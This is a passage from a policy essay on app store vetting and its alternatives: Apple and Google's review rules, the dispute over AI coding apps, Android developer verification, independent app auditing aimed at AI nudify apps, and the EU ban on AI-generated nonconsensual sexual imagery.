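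The model leaves out what happens to an app after a store refuses it. If the app can move to another store, a penalty on only one store would achieve little.

### Would rival stores lower their standards?

Apple's best argument is that a bad app hurts the reputation of the whole phone. An iPhone owner who loses money to a fake banking app may buy a different phone next time, which would cost Apple much more than the commission on one app. A small store has less reason to be careful, because it has no phone sales to protect and Apple gets some of the blame for the bad apps it carries. This is a good reason for a baseline check on every app, whichever store sells it.

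Apple also expects customers to struggle with several stores that each have their own rules. Brussels Signal reports that Apple warned of confusion and "lookalike apps", and that Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, called Apple's statement a lobbying paper driven by profit. Apple does have a financial interest, but that doesn't show that its warning about confusion is wrong. In the model, confusion turns the second row into the third.

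*The DMA's Challenge to User Safety*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, uses the porn app Hot Tub to argue that the DMA, improperly applied, can undermine safety mechanisms that consumers rely on. The app shows that a rival store will carry something Apple refuses. But people who rely on Apple's choices can keep using only the App Store, and Epic's store didn't carry Hot Tub either. The Android stores described earlier ranged from almost as clean as Google Play to far worse. Competition seems to make standards vary more between stores rather than lower them everywhere, so the harm depends on how many customers the laxest store attracts.

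Apple can also point to its scale. A company that sees payments across millions of apps can spot patterns that a small store would miss, and Apple says the App Store stopped more than $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions in 2025. Landis and colleagues reply that stores could share such data, and that the rules on opening up app stores would not stop Apple from requiring its rivals to do so. They think even the existing official stores would benefit from sharing data with each other.

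### Does a monopolist have reason to review badly?

An iPhone owner who is unhappy with App Review usually has to buy another phone to avoid it, so the risk of losing customers over one bad app puts little pressure on Apple. In December 2026, Apple removed more than a dozen apps that impersonated Meta's advertising manager, but only after an outside investigation, according to AppleInsider's *Apple pulls fake Meta Ads Manager apps, but ignores the larger pattern* (2026). That is consistent with Apple having little competitive pressure to review apps carefully, though rival stores might have missed the apps too.

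Critics add that Apple and Google profit from harmful apps, since they take a share of what nudify apps sell. The commission is a conflict of interest, but it probably isn't the main reason these apps got through. Apple has always refused pornography, which would presumably sell well, so it does give up commission when a product would embarrass it. Neglect is at least as good an explanation as greed, because nudify apps caused Apple little trouble until a journalist or prosecutor noticed them.

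ARTICLE 19 and the German civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte make a broader case for competition in their complaint to the Commission, *Apple's Business Terms Restrict the Ability of Business and End Users* (2025). They point out that Mac owners can install software from any source, that many companies compete to protect them, and that Apple still calls the Mac secure. They also call notarization a single point of failure. Because Apple encrypts apps after checking them, outside auditors can't confirm that the installed app matches the developer's published code.

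They propose letting developers sign their own apps and distribute them without notarization. Their Mac comparison shows that a computer can be reasonably safe without mandatory human review, but not that a phone would be just as safe, since children and people with no interest in security software also carry phones. Their proposal would also remove Apple's power to withdraw its signature from a dangerous app. The point about auditors is harder to answer, and Apple could address it without giving up notarization.

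### Who pays for the reviewers?

Lower commissions could leave less money for app review while the workload is growing. *Vibecoded apps are flooding Apple's App Store* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that submissions to the App Store have doubled this year as AI tools make apps easier to build. In June, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said the store was receiving well over 1,000 submissions an hour (9to5Mac, *Apple tightens App Review Guidelines against apps that 'do not add value'*).

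At 1,000 submissions an hour, Apple receives nearly 8.8 million a year. If a reviewer costing $60 an hour spent 15 minutes on each, the total would be about $130 million. Spending an hour on each would cost about $530 million. Apple has promoted a study that estimated 2025 sales through App Store apps at $1.4 trillion, with more than 90% free of commission, so up to $140 billion could carry one. If Apple collected 15% on only a tenth of that, it would receive $2.1 billion, about four times the cost of the hour-long reviews.

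Apple could therefore cut its commission substantially and still review apps more thoroughly than it does now. A high commission also does not guarantee good review, because Apple does not have to spend the money on it.

Funding is a more serious problem for small stores. A store with $2 million in yearly sales and a 10% commission earns $200,000. Spending 15 minutes on each of 5,000 submissions would cost $75,000, and spending an hour on each would cost $300,000, more than the store earns. If the Coalition for App Fairness is right that Apple's 5% charge will keep rival stores small, the charge will make it harder for them to pay reviewers. Apple could reply that it already does part of their checking through notarization, and that the coalition's members haven't promised to spend what they save on safety.

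A new store can also rely on another store's checks. Google objected that sharing its app catalogue would let rivals benefit from its vetting without paying for it. Landis and colleagues compare this with a South Korean case in which the internet company Naver made the same complaint about property listings it had checked. The objection has some merit because a store that can borrow checks has less reason to build its own. But Google has to vet apps for its own store anyway, so sharing the results adds little to its costs.

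### Telling a sound objection from a pretext

Landis and colleagues based their framework on 14 EU competition cases involving orders or commitments to open digital products to outsiders. Besides engineering and vetting concerns, they describe a hybrid of the two, which arises when a company has kept a feature for its own products. To open the feature, the company has to build access for outsiders and also decide who gets it. The iPhone's contactless payment system is one example, and the dispute over AI assistants on Android looks like another. They think hybrid cases need particular care because the company has two ways to keep a competitor out.

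They ask four questions about any security objection:

1. Where do the company's financial interests conflict with opening up?
2. Does the security argument favour the same outcome as those interests?
3. What would the company have to change in order to open up?
4. What trade-offs does the company already make between security and other goals, and would opening up change them?

The fourth question is the most useful in a vetting case because it lets an outsider compare a restriction with risks the company already accepts. Landis and colleagues don't set a threshold, but their evidence helps sort four of Apple's rules.

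| Apple's rule | What supports it | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Apple must check outside apps for malware | Some vetting is needed to keep phones as safe as they are now | Little, if the check doesn't favour Apple's own products |
| Customers must pay for digital goods through Apple | Apple can check payments and handle refunds | Apps could always take other payments for physical goods |
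| Every browser must use Apple's browser engine (dropped in the EU and Japan) | A flawed engine can expose users to attacks | Other operating systems had no such rule, and nobody has shown that Apple's engine is safer |
| Large developers owed a fee for each user's first install in a year (replaced in the EU) | Apple said the money supported its tools, including security | Updates counted as installs, so the fee discouraged security fixes |

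Apple's old conditions for opening a marketplace also look weak as security measures. Before August 2026, an operator could qualify with either a €1 million letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay if the operator couldn't) or a long record with Apple and a very popular app, much like the old test for web distribution. A bank guarantee may protect developers if a store goes bankrupt, but it doesn't protect users from malware. The App Fair Project, a non-profit that wanted to distribute free apps, had to appeal publicly for the money. ARTICLE 19 and its partner suggested insurance or escrow (money held by a third party) as a less restrictive alternative.

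Answering these questions takes information that regulators often lack. The economist Fiona Scott Morton told a conference in Brussels that only business users can assess whether a gatekeeper complies with the DMA, because the regulator doesn't understand the technology. But those users are often the gatekeeper's competitors, so they have a financial interest in the answer.

### Apple and the AI app-building tools

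Apple's dispute with Replit, Vibecode and Anything is a good test of the framework. With these "vibe coding" tools, people describe an app in ordinary language, an AI model writes the code, and they try out the result on a phone. Apple's guideline 2.5.2 forbids apps from downloading or running code that adds or changes features. Apple's developer licence is looser and allows some downloaded code that doesn't change the app's main purpose.

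Apple approved the vibe coding app Anything in November 2025 and began blocking its updates in December. Its developers say Apple rejected all four technical fixes they tried (9to5Mac's *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps*). Apple removed the app on 26 March 2026, restored it by 3 April and removed it again a few days later. Replit couldn't update its iPhone app for four months.

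Apple says it has no rule against vibe coding and that it stayed in contact with the developer about the violations. It says it is concerned about apps that run code that changes how they or other apps work. The best argument for caution, made in AppleInsider's *Apple's treatment of AI coding apps could be shifting with Replit update* (2026), is that such a tool can end up letting people run software nobody has reviewed.

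Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, denied that the app downloads new code after approval and said he would prove it in court (iClarified, *Replit CEO Says Apple's App Store Block Justification Is a 'Total Lie'*, 2026). Start-ups told the *Financial Times* that Apple's enforcement was "erratic", according to heise online's *Vibe-Coding*. David George of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Replit, said security was not a good reason for the restrictions. In *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store*, Tsai asked why Apple had blocked only the updates if the apps broke a long-standing rule.

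Apple had a commercial reason to restrict these tools. They compete with Xcode, its own programming software, which gained AI agents in February 2026 while Replit was blocked. They can also produce web apps that people use without the App Store. But Apple can earn commission on the App Store apps they produce, and Anything, one of the tools, says its users have published thousands. Both the security argument and most of Apple's commercial interests favoured restriction, so the restrictions alone are weak evidence of Apple's motive.

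According to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026), people familiar with the talks said Apple would probably approve Replit if it opened generated apps in an outside browser instead of a window inside Replit. Apple has a sound reason to want this, because a page inside an app can sometimes use functions that the phone has granted to the app, such as the camera, while a page in Safari needs its own permission. But Apple already has a narrower rule for this risk. It allows mini apps, which are small programs that run inside another app, but forbids developers to give them access to the phone's built-in functions without permission (Open Terms Archive's *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*). Apple could have applied the same condition to Replit's previews of generated apps.

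The request to Vibecode is harder to defend. Apple's reviewers reportedly indicated they would approve its updates if it stopped generating software for Apple devices. An iPhone app made with Vibecode would still have to pass App Review before reaching the public through the App Store, so the condition does little to protect the public, but it does remove a competitor to Xcode.

Apple also seems to have treated similar fixes differently. Anything's developers submitted an update that moved previews to a browser, much as Apple reportedly wanted Replit to do, but Apple blocked it and pulled the app, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). The fixes may have differed technically in a way that neither side has described. On 15 May, Masad said Replit had "worked things out with Apple" and released its update, but neither company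 explained what had changed.

The rule is sound, since the disguised nudify apps used much the same route. But Replit and Anything were much easier to catch because they were open about what they were doing, while the nudify apps hid it. Whatever Apple's motive, a rule enforced mainly against developers who disclose what they do gives poor protection.

### The Justice Department's case

The US Justice Department made a similar complaint about mini apps before the dispute over AI tools began. In March 2024, it sued Apple for illegally maintaining a smartphone monopoly, alleging that the company "strategically broadened, and aggressively enforced" its guidelines to stop apps from hosting mini programs, the department's term for mini apps.

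The department's best argument is that people who shop, bank and play games through mini programs inside one large app have less reason to stay with the iPhone if that app also runs on Android. That would give Apple a motive to restrict mini programs even if they were perfectly safe.

Apple can reply that a host app full of unreviewed programs is a risk, as the custom chatbots described earlier show. The judges in Epic's case against Apple accepted its security reasons as genuine, though they were considering different restrictions. But Apple now allows mini apps under conditions, which suggests it can manage the risk without keeping them out. The court has to decide whether Apple had kept them out, and why.

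If the government won and Apple had to loosen these rules further, host apps would do more of the reviewing. Host apps that took a share of mini apps' sales would have a reason to tolerate harmful ones.

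## Could identity checks, approved stores or independent reviewers replace the gatekeeper's review?

If Apple and Google do less checking of apps, someone else has to do more of it. Google has begun asking Android developers to prove who they are, and both companies set conditions for rival stores, but neither measure covers what an AI service produces. An outside body could test this output. None seems to do so for phone apps yet, although other industries have similar reviewers.

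### Checking who made the app

Google's developer verification applies to certified Android devices, which are the phones and tablets that come with Google's own apps. Google's *Frequently asked questions* and the guides around it describe this procedure:

1. The developer opens an account, pays $25 and proves their identity. Individuals may have to send a government photo ID and proof of address. Organisations send registration documents and a representative's photo ID. They also need a free company number from Dun & Bradstreet, which can take 28 days to arrive.
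2. The developer registers each app's package name, a unique identifier that stays the same through every update. To prove ownership, they upload a copy of the app signed with its secret key.
3. When someone installs an app, a Google service on the phone called Android Developer Verifier checks whether a verified developer has registered it.
4. If so, the app installs as before. If not, the phone blocks it unless the owner has completed a procedure that Google calls the "advanced flow", or installs the app with a developer tool called ADB.

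Google registers most Google Play apps automatically. Students and hobbyists can skip the fee and the ID check by opening a limited account, which lets them share an app with a small number of devices. Google has raised that number from 20 to 50 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Companies don't have to register apps they install on their staff's managed phones.

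The advanced flow is deliberately slow. According to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026), the owner opens the phone's developer options, allows apps from unverified developers, unlocks the phone again and confirms that nobody is pressuring them to do this. They then restart the phone, which cuts off a caller or anyone watching the screen remotely, and wait 24 hours. After that, they can confirm the change and allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. They still see a warning before each installation, but they can tap past it.

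The wait makes sense against fraud in which a caller frightens someone into installing a fake banking app before they have time to think. It should work less well against a swindler who has spent weeks winning the victim's trust and can easily wait another day. Google doesn't seem to have published a trial of the wait in either case. The advanced flow delays someone who wants a nudify app by a single day, and if they choose the indefinite setting, they never have to wait again.

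Google started verification on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, but only for apps from seven stores. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) lists them as Google Play and the stores of Samsung, Honor, Oppo, Xiaomi, Vivo and Transsion. Apps from any other store, or straight from a website, install as before. The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven stores and will extend to every other source over several months.

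The first phase therefore leaves out the browsers and messaging apps that Google blames for more than 95% of installs of major financial-fraud malware. Fraud trends in those four countries before 2027 will be very weak evidence of whether verification works.

Google also says registered apps now account for over 99% of Android installs. In June, Google (2026) had said only that they made up "a large majority" of installs from outside Google Play. These figures suggest most users will notice no change. They don't show that registered apps are safe, and the malware that worries Google is probably concentrated in unregistered apps.

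Better evidence comes from Google Play, which introduced similar identity requirements in 2023, according to 9to5Google's *Google will require developer verification to install Android apps, including sideloading*. Google says identity checks there have helped against malware, according to Tom's Guide's *Google wants to fight Android malware by making sideloading more difficult*. That is plausible, since a fraudster who has to find a new identity after every removal can't return as quickly. But in January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project found 55 apps on Google Play that could undress or partly undress a woman in a photograph, and their developers had presumably passed the same checks.

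### The open-source objection

F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, has been the most prominent opponent of Google's new requirement. *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree* (Ticong, 2025) reports that F-Droid reviews apps to exclude advertisements and trackers. It therefore already does some of the vetting that Google says is missing elsewhere. Board member Marc Prud'hommeaux called the requirement a "choke point".

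The practical difficulty is with step 2 of Google's procedure. Volunteers in many countries write the apps F-Droid distributes, and some have stopped maintaining them. According to heise online's *F-Droid*, the project says it can't claim an app's identity on its author's behalf or force independent contributors to register with Google. F-Droid predicts that the rule will end the project in its present form.

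Google has partly addressed this. It has published a guide to registering apps from open-source catalogues, the limited account is free, and anyone willing to go through the advanced flow can still install any unregistered app. But the limited account covers only 50 devices, which is no use to an app with 50,000 users. And if a user turns the advanced flow off, or enables it for only seven days and lets it lapse, the phone will block updates to unregistered apps, including security fixes.

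More than 30 organisations made a broader complaint in an open letter to Google on 24 February 2026, republished by one of them, the software company Nextcloud (2026). They argue that Android already protects people without a central register. CADE's *Civil society groups oppose Google’s planned mandatory developer registration for Android* lists these protections, which include keeping apps isolated from each other, permission requests, warnings and Play Protect. The protections are real, but they haven't stopped frauds in which victims grant the permissions and dismiss the warnings themselves, so the letter is more convincing about the drawbacks of verification than about whether it is needed.

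The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more worried about what governments will do with a list of nearly every Android developer. It gives the example of someone who writes a VPN app for dissidents in a country that punishes such work. To reach ordinary users, that developer has to trust Google not to hand over their name. The EFF adds that the ICEBlock removals give American developers of apps that track immigration raids the same reason to worry.

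Malware scanners don't create this risk, because they don't need to know who the developer is. An anonymous developer can still use the advanced flow, but an app like ICEBlock is meant for the general public, and few people will restart their phones and wait a day to install it. Developers in countries under American sanctions can't verify. Google doesn't run the checks on phones in comprehensively sanctioned countries, but a developer there still loses ordinary users abroad, such as emigrants.

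Osservatorio Nessuno's *Google is turning Android into a walled garden monopoly* (2026) points to F-Droid's use of reproducible builds as a better safeguard. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the published source code and get a file identical to the one being distributed, so outsiders can confirm that nothing was added. This is better evidence about an app's code than a check of the developer's identity. But it requires public source code, so it can't be a rule for every app, and a reproducible app can still send photos to a server whose code isn't public.

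### What a name says about an AI service

According to Google's guidance, developer verification "does not collect information about the app content or functionality", so a developer can register without breaking a promise of secrecy to a client. The register lists a person or company, a package name and a key. These entries stay the same when the developer replaces a remote model or deletes its filters, and they don't show who supplies the model or pays for the servers.

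Identity checks are still useful after somebody has found the harm, because police know where to start and a store can look for the same developer's other apps. AI Forensics had to link its 444 app records by following advertisements and website configurations. If a few companies had registered most of those apps, Google could have produced the same list by searching its own records. That search would have found much less if the operators had used a different front company for every few apps.

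A business of this kind can afford to set up front companies. AppMagic estimates that the 64 apps on the Tech Transparency Project's January list had taken in an average of about $1.8 million each, so a $25 fee and the cost of registering a company wouldn't deter a successful developer.

Verification could become much more powerful if Google cancelled registrations over content. According to Google's guide for developers, linking apps to their makers helps the company to "enforce safety policies, and remove malicious networks". If Google cancelled a developer's registration for selling an undressing app anywhere, ordinary users could no longer install that developer's apps from any source. Such a policy would give Google roughly the power over Android that Apple has over the iPhone. A campaigner against nudify apps might welcome that, but the EFF fears exactly this power, which Google could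 also use to block ICEBlock.

### Approving the store

A company can also approve stores and leave them to judge the apps. One approval then covers thousands of apps, and the store that collects customers' payments also handles their complaints.

Google first described its version, Registered App Stores, in *A new era for choice and openness* as a programme for stores that meet "certain quality and safety benchmarks". Stores outside the United States could apply from 27 October 2026, and Google set the launch for 1 December. *Android opens enrollment for program that brings one-tap sideloading for app stores* (McNeal, 2026) explains that a registered store gets one-tap installation without a second system warning and can update apps in the background. Registration is optional, and a store that doesn't register keeps the old installation process.

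InternetUA's *Google відкрила заявки до програми альтернативних магазинів Android* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Ars Technica, lists Google's conditions for alternative Android app stores. An operator must show that it protects intellectual property, removes illegal content and has a privacy policy. It must also maintain safeguards against malware and upload a copy of every app it carries. The programme costs $10,000 a year, payable before Google considers the application, and Google may charge for extra reviews if it finds malware problems.

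Only the malware condition includes a measurement. According to McNeal, the extra fees apply when the malware in a store's catalogue exceeds a threshold, so a store that screens badly pays more. This kind of penalty could make checking worthwhile for a rival store. For illegal content, the store submits documents. Google could use them to ask how the store handles complaints, but a good policy is easy to write, and the condition doesn't cover a nudify app in a country where such apps are legal.

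Under the terms that follow from the Epic ruling, rival stores in the United States "are not governed by Google Play's content and other policies", according to Google's *Play developers’ app and game listings in the US*, so Google's ban on apps that claim to undress people doesn't apply to them. There has been little chance to see how they use that freedom. In August, the subscription-software company RevenueCat (2026) could find only one enrolled store in Google Play, Aptoide Games. It calculates that the court's remedies end around 1 November 2027.

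Under its August terms, Apple mostly asks marketplace operators for financial evidence, such as a credit score or an audit. This can show that a store is unlikely to disappear with its developers' money, but an accountant auditing the books has no reason to check whether anyone reads the complaints. Apple also requires marketplaces to monitor their apps continuously, but there seems to be no public record of how well any of them does it.

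So neither company tests how well a store's moderation works. An auditor could easily do so by submitting dummy apps with known faults, reporting some harmful apps already in the store, and timing the response. The DSA makes the largest platforms, including both official stores, pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their duties, and auditors could add such a test to it. The requirement doesn't cover small marketplaces.

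It is harder to decide what to do with a store that fails. Suppose a store carries 5,000 apps and refuses to remove 20 nudify apps among them. Suspending the store would also cut users off from the other 4,980 apps, so a regulator or platform will rarely do it, and the store's owner will know that. Fees that rise with the number of failures are easier to use. But Google and Apple compete with the stores they would be charging, and Google's conditions already give it a full copy of each rival's catalogue.

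### Reviewers who don't own the platform

An outside reviewer doesn't gain customers when a rival store fails. Several existing schemes come close to what AI apps would need.

**Laboratories.** The App Defense Alliance, an industry body that Google, Meta and Microsoft steer, runs a scheme in which a developer hires an approved laboratory to test an app against a public security checklist. The laboratory checks, for example, whether the app encrypts the data it sends and stores passwords safely. Developers can show on an app's Google Play page that it passed. The checklist is designed to test whether an honest app is well built, so a carefully engineered nudify app could pass.

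**Age-rating boards.** On Google Play and several console stores, developers fill in one questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition, a partnership of national and regional boards, and quickly get a rating for each region. The boards can correct a rating later. Like Apple's own age ratings, these ratings depend on developers answering honestly.

The British government published a voluntary code of practice on security and privacy for app store operators and developers in December 2022. It asks stores to remove an app within 48 hours of confirming that it is malicious, and to give developers usable reasons for a rejection. Nobody outside the companies checks each app, so the code still relies on the companies' own reviewers.

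**Notified bodies.** EU law requires outside approval for many medical devices and some other risky products. National authorities approve private organisations, called notified bodies, to do the checking. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body that checks its product.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who answers for a mistake | Speed | Does it test AI output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App security laboratories | The developer | Mostly the developer | Days to weeks | No |
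| Age-rating questionnaire | Free to the developer | The developer, for false answers | Minutes | No |
| British code of practice | The store, through its own staff | Nobody, as the code is voluntary | 48 hours for confirmed malware | No |
| Notified bodies | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, and sometimes the body | Often months | Only if the product contains AI |

Two old scandals show how such reviewers cope with a product that isn't what they approved.

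In 2004 the ESRB, the American games ratings board, rated *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* as suitable for players aged 17 and over. In June 2005 a hobbyist released a program that unlocked a sex scene the developers had disabled but left in the game's files. About six weeks later the board changed the rating to adults only, and large retailers stopped selling that version. The board also told publishers to declare such leftover material in future. It could do this because the scene was on every disc, where anyone could examine it, whereas a scene on a server could have been removed before the board looked.

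The second case is closer to a server that changes after approval. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse got approval for its breast implants and then filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections of the company's quality controls in advance, and the company hid the evidence each time. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to visit unannounced or to test the devices, but had to act on signs that something was wrong. French and German courts then reached different answers on whether women with the implants could claim compensation from TÜV Rheinland. EU rules for medical devices now require unannounced inspections at least once every five years, which would be far too infrequent for an app.

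Existing tests of AI behaviour assess models, not apps. In December 2024 MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium, released AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts about subjects such as self-harm and sexual crimes. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train for them. A model can earn a good grade and still do harm in an app whose developer has switched off the filters. The EU's certification scheme for AI assistants on Android will assess finished products, but it is meant to protect the phone's owner.

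### Who should pay the reviewer?

The weakness of most of these schemes is that the company under review hires the laboratory that reviews it, and can go to a more lenient one next time.

Pollution control provides unusually good evidence on independent reviewers. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a random half of the factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the old rules reported a suspiciously large number of readings just below the legal limit. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories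 polluted less.

Apps are harder to audit than Gujarat's factories, because consent is harder to measure than smoke and an app can detect an inspector's phone and hide harmful behaviour during the test. But the incentive problem is the same, and the remedy would carry over to app-testing laboratories with little change.

### A design for AI apps

An independent review of AI apps could work as follows. The particular numbers are only suggestions.

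1. **Scope.** A published list says which outputs fail an app, beginning with sexual images of a real person made without consent. The review covers apps that send a user's photos or messages to a generative model, once they pass 50,000 installs or attract a credible complaint.
2. **Before approval.** The developer says which companies supply its model and hosting, and provides access to every paid tier. A laboratory chosen at random tries the app, using pictures of adults who don't exist.
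3. **After approval.** The laboratory comes back at random times, without notice, as an ordinary customer. It opens the app through advertisements as well as from the store page, pays for subscriptions, and uses different phones and networks.
4. **Complaints.** Anybody can ask for a test, including someone who has found a fake picture of herself and has never used the app. The laboratory runs it within two days.
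5. **Failure.** A second laboratory has to reproduce the result. The reviewing body then notifies every store, along with Apple and Google, and they stop new installs until the developer has fixed the fault.
6. **Money.** All stores pay a levy in proportion to their sales, so no developer chooses or pays its own examiner.

Testers at a reviewing body would need legal protection, because testing whether an app can undress people in photos can create an illegal image. In November 2025 the British government announced plans to let authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce child abuse material, and app reviewers would need similar permission.

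The cost of laboratory testing looks manageable. If 2,000 apps were in scope and a laboratory spent three hours a month on each at $60 an hour, the total would be about $4.3 million a year. AppMagic estimated revenue of $3.9 billion for the 135 apps on the Tech Transparency Project's October list.

The pet-portrait editor described earlier, which undresses people only for customers who arrive through certain advertisements, is hard to catch with this design. The entry test finds nothing because the hidden function isn't there yet.

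Returning to the app from its store page finds nothing either, however often the laboratory tries. Everything depends on arriving the way the customers do. Suppose the laboratory follows the advertisements, and the developer's server still recognises a tester eight times in ten and shows only the pet editor. One visit then has a 20% chance of exposing the function. The chance that at least one of ten visits does so is

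1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

This assumes that each visit has an independent chance of going undetected by the server. If the laboratory always connects from the same network, the server may detect all ten visits, so varying the phones and connections matters more than adding more visits.

The tests would also need to come at random times, because if they came on the first of each month, the developer would switch the function off for the day. With random tests averaging one a month, the hidden function would typically run for about a month before the next round, and longer if that round missed it. That would be an improvement on the network WIRED described, which had been publishing disguised apps for around a year, but many people could still have their pictures altered in that month.

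A determined operator would adapt. It might unlock the function only for customers who had paid for two months, so the laboratory would have to maintain old accounts. It might stop advertising openly and recruit through private chat groups, which would be harder to monitor but would also bring in fewer customers. It could also fix the fault after a failed test and reintroduce it a week later, so a developer should lose its account after a second failure within a year.

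### A right of appeal

A laboratory that tests thousands of apps will accuse some honest developers. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 apps undress people, and a test catches 90% of those but also wrongly fails 2% of the other 1,900. The laboratory would flag 90 apps that undress people and 38 that don't, so about 30% of its accusations would be wrong. If a second laboratory had to reproduce each result, and the two made their mistakes independently, the wrong accusations would fall to about one and 81 of the 100 undressing apps would still be caught. Their mistakes won't be fully independent, because both may misjudge the same ambiguous swimwear filter.

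Developers already have some rights. Apple's App Review Board hears appeals, although Apple also made the original decision. In the EU, the DSA requires platforms to give reasons for a removal and to handle complaints free of charge. A developer who is still unhappy can take the dispute to a certified outside body of their choice. The person in the picture can do the same if she reported an app and the platform left it up. But the outside body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform doesn't have to accept its decision. Small companies are also exempt, with the limits at 50 staff and €10 million in annual turnover, so a small marketplace may not have to offer developers a complaints procedure or an outside appeal.

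Ninety days without new customers could put a small app out of business. A better procedure would start by giving the developer the evidence, including the request, the time, the account and the resulting image, while keeping the image private. Apple's letter closing an AI photo app maker's account, which named no app, version or date, shows why this needs to be a rule. A panel with no role in the test could then decide within two weeks. In the meantime, the stores would block only new installs, or only the feature in question if the developer can switch it off separately. If the panel overturned the decision, the developer would receive compensation from the levy, which would also give the reviewing body a reason to be careful.

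The published list of failing outputs also protects against government pressure. A government that wanted ICEBlock removed would have no grounds to ask this reviewer, because a map of immigration agents isn't on the list. It could try to change the list, but it would have to do so in public, which is harder than phoning a company.

### How the alternatives compare with notarization

| | Notarization | Developer verification | Store approval | Independent review |
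|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | Scans every app, and a person tries it | Makes it harder to return under a new name | Google's scheme charges more above a malware threshold | Would rely on existing scanners |
| Harmful output | Mostly outside its rules | Not checked | Left to each store, apart from illegal content | Tested before and after approval |
| Speed | Can delay each update, but can stop new installs quickly | Under ten minutes to register an app, by Google's estimate, once the developer is verified | One decision for a whole catalogue | Two days after a complaint, up to a month or more without one |
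| Cost | Apple pays for the checks | $25 for most developers, plus lost anonymity | $10,000 a year for Google's scheme outside the US | Perhaps $4.3 million a year for 2,000 apps, plus appeals |
| Risk of abuse by the reviewer | High, since Apple competes with the apps and stores it checks | High if Google or a government uses the register to block or identify people | High, since Google and Apple compete with the stores | Lower, if laboratories are assigned at random and the list stays narrow |

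The last column describes a proposal, so it deserves more suspicion than the others, which describe systems companies already run. An independent reviewer also could not block an app by itself. On the iPhone, only Apple can withdraw the signature that an app needs. On Android, Google's register will come closest to doing the same from 2027, though the advanced flow will remain a way around it. The proposal would move the judgment about an app away from Apple and Google but leave them with the power to block it, so a law or contract would have to oblige them to use that power when the reviewer finds a fault.

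## Can the law act on the AI service itself instead of the app store?

The law can act on the AI service directly. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, whether customers reach them through an app or a website. An app store can block only the app. But many operators are anonymous or based abroad, so authorities will often have to act through the companies that supply them, which include others besides the two app stores.

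### What a nudify service depends on

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* sorts the technology behind AI-made intimate images into 11 categories. The table covers the categories a nudify service needs to run and to find customers. The hosting and sign-in figures come from a 2025 audit of 85 nudify sites by Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

| What the service needs | What researchers found | Does cutting it off affect a web-only service? |
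|---|---|---|
| An AI model | Almost 35,000 downloadable "deepfake" variants of image models, most of them sexual | Only if the operator rents the model |
| Hosting or content delivery | Amazon and Cloudflare served 62 of the 85 sites | Yes |
| Sign-in | Google's sign-in worked on 53 of the 85 | Yes |
| Payment | Operators take cards and cryptocurrency | Yes for cards, hardly for cryptocurrency |
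| Advertising and referral links | 34 services drew 24 million visitors in September 2023 | Yes |
| Search engines | Searches such as "undress app" led to a nudify tool within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing | Yes |
| App stores | Dozens of nudify apps in each official store | No |

App stores have no power over a service that runs only on the web. The other companies it relies on have some, but the operator can replace some of them. A site that loses Google's sign-in can ask for an email address and a password instead, and one that loses its host can rent another, though perhaps a slower or less reliable one. Card payments are probably the hardest to replace, since a few networks handle most of them and many customers won't bother to buy cryptocurrency. In August 2025, 47 attorneys general asked six payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to refuse to serve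 sellers of these tools.

Models are the easiest to move. In April 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that depict real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to another site, Hugging Face. An operator who has downloaded a model can run it without anyone's permission.

The closure of Mr. Deepfakes is the best evidence that a supplier can shut down a service by cutting it off. The site, which had more than 650,000 users and was used for sharing sexual deepfakes, closed in May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. It also said it had lost data, so the supplier's decision alone may not have caused the closure.

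Cutting off suppliers suits a site that does nothing else, but not Grok, because a host that dropped X to stop Grok's pictures would take down everything else on X. For a general product, the law has to specify what the company behind it must prevent.

### What the EU has banned

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The amendment bans AI systems that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Nobody may put such a system on the EU market, put it into service or use it. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

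Many image generators can produce such pictures if someone tries hard enough, so the law has to say which ones count. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions. A provider, roughly the company that offers the system, breaks the law if either of these is true:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

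Someone who merely uses a system breaks the law only by using it to make such material.

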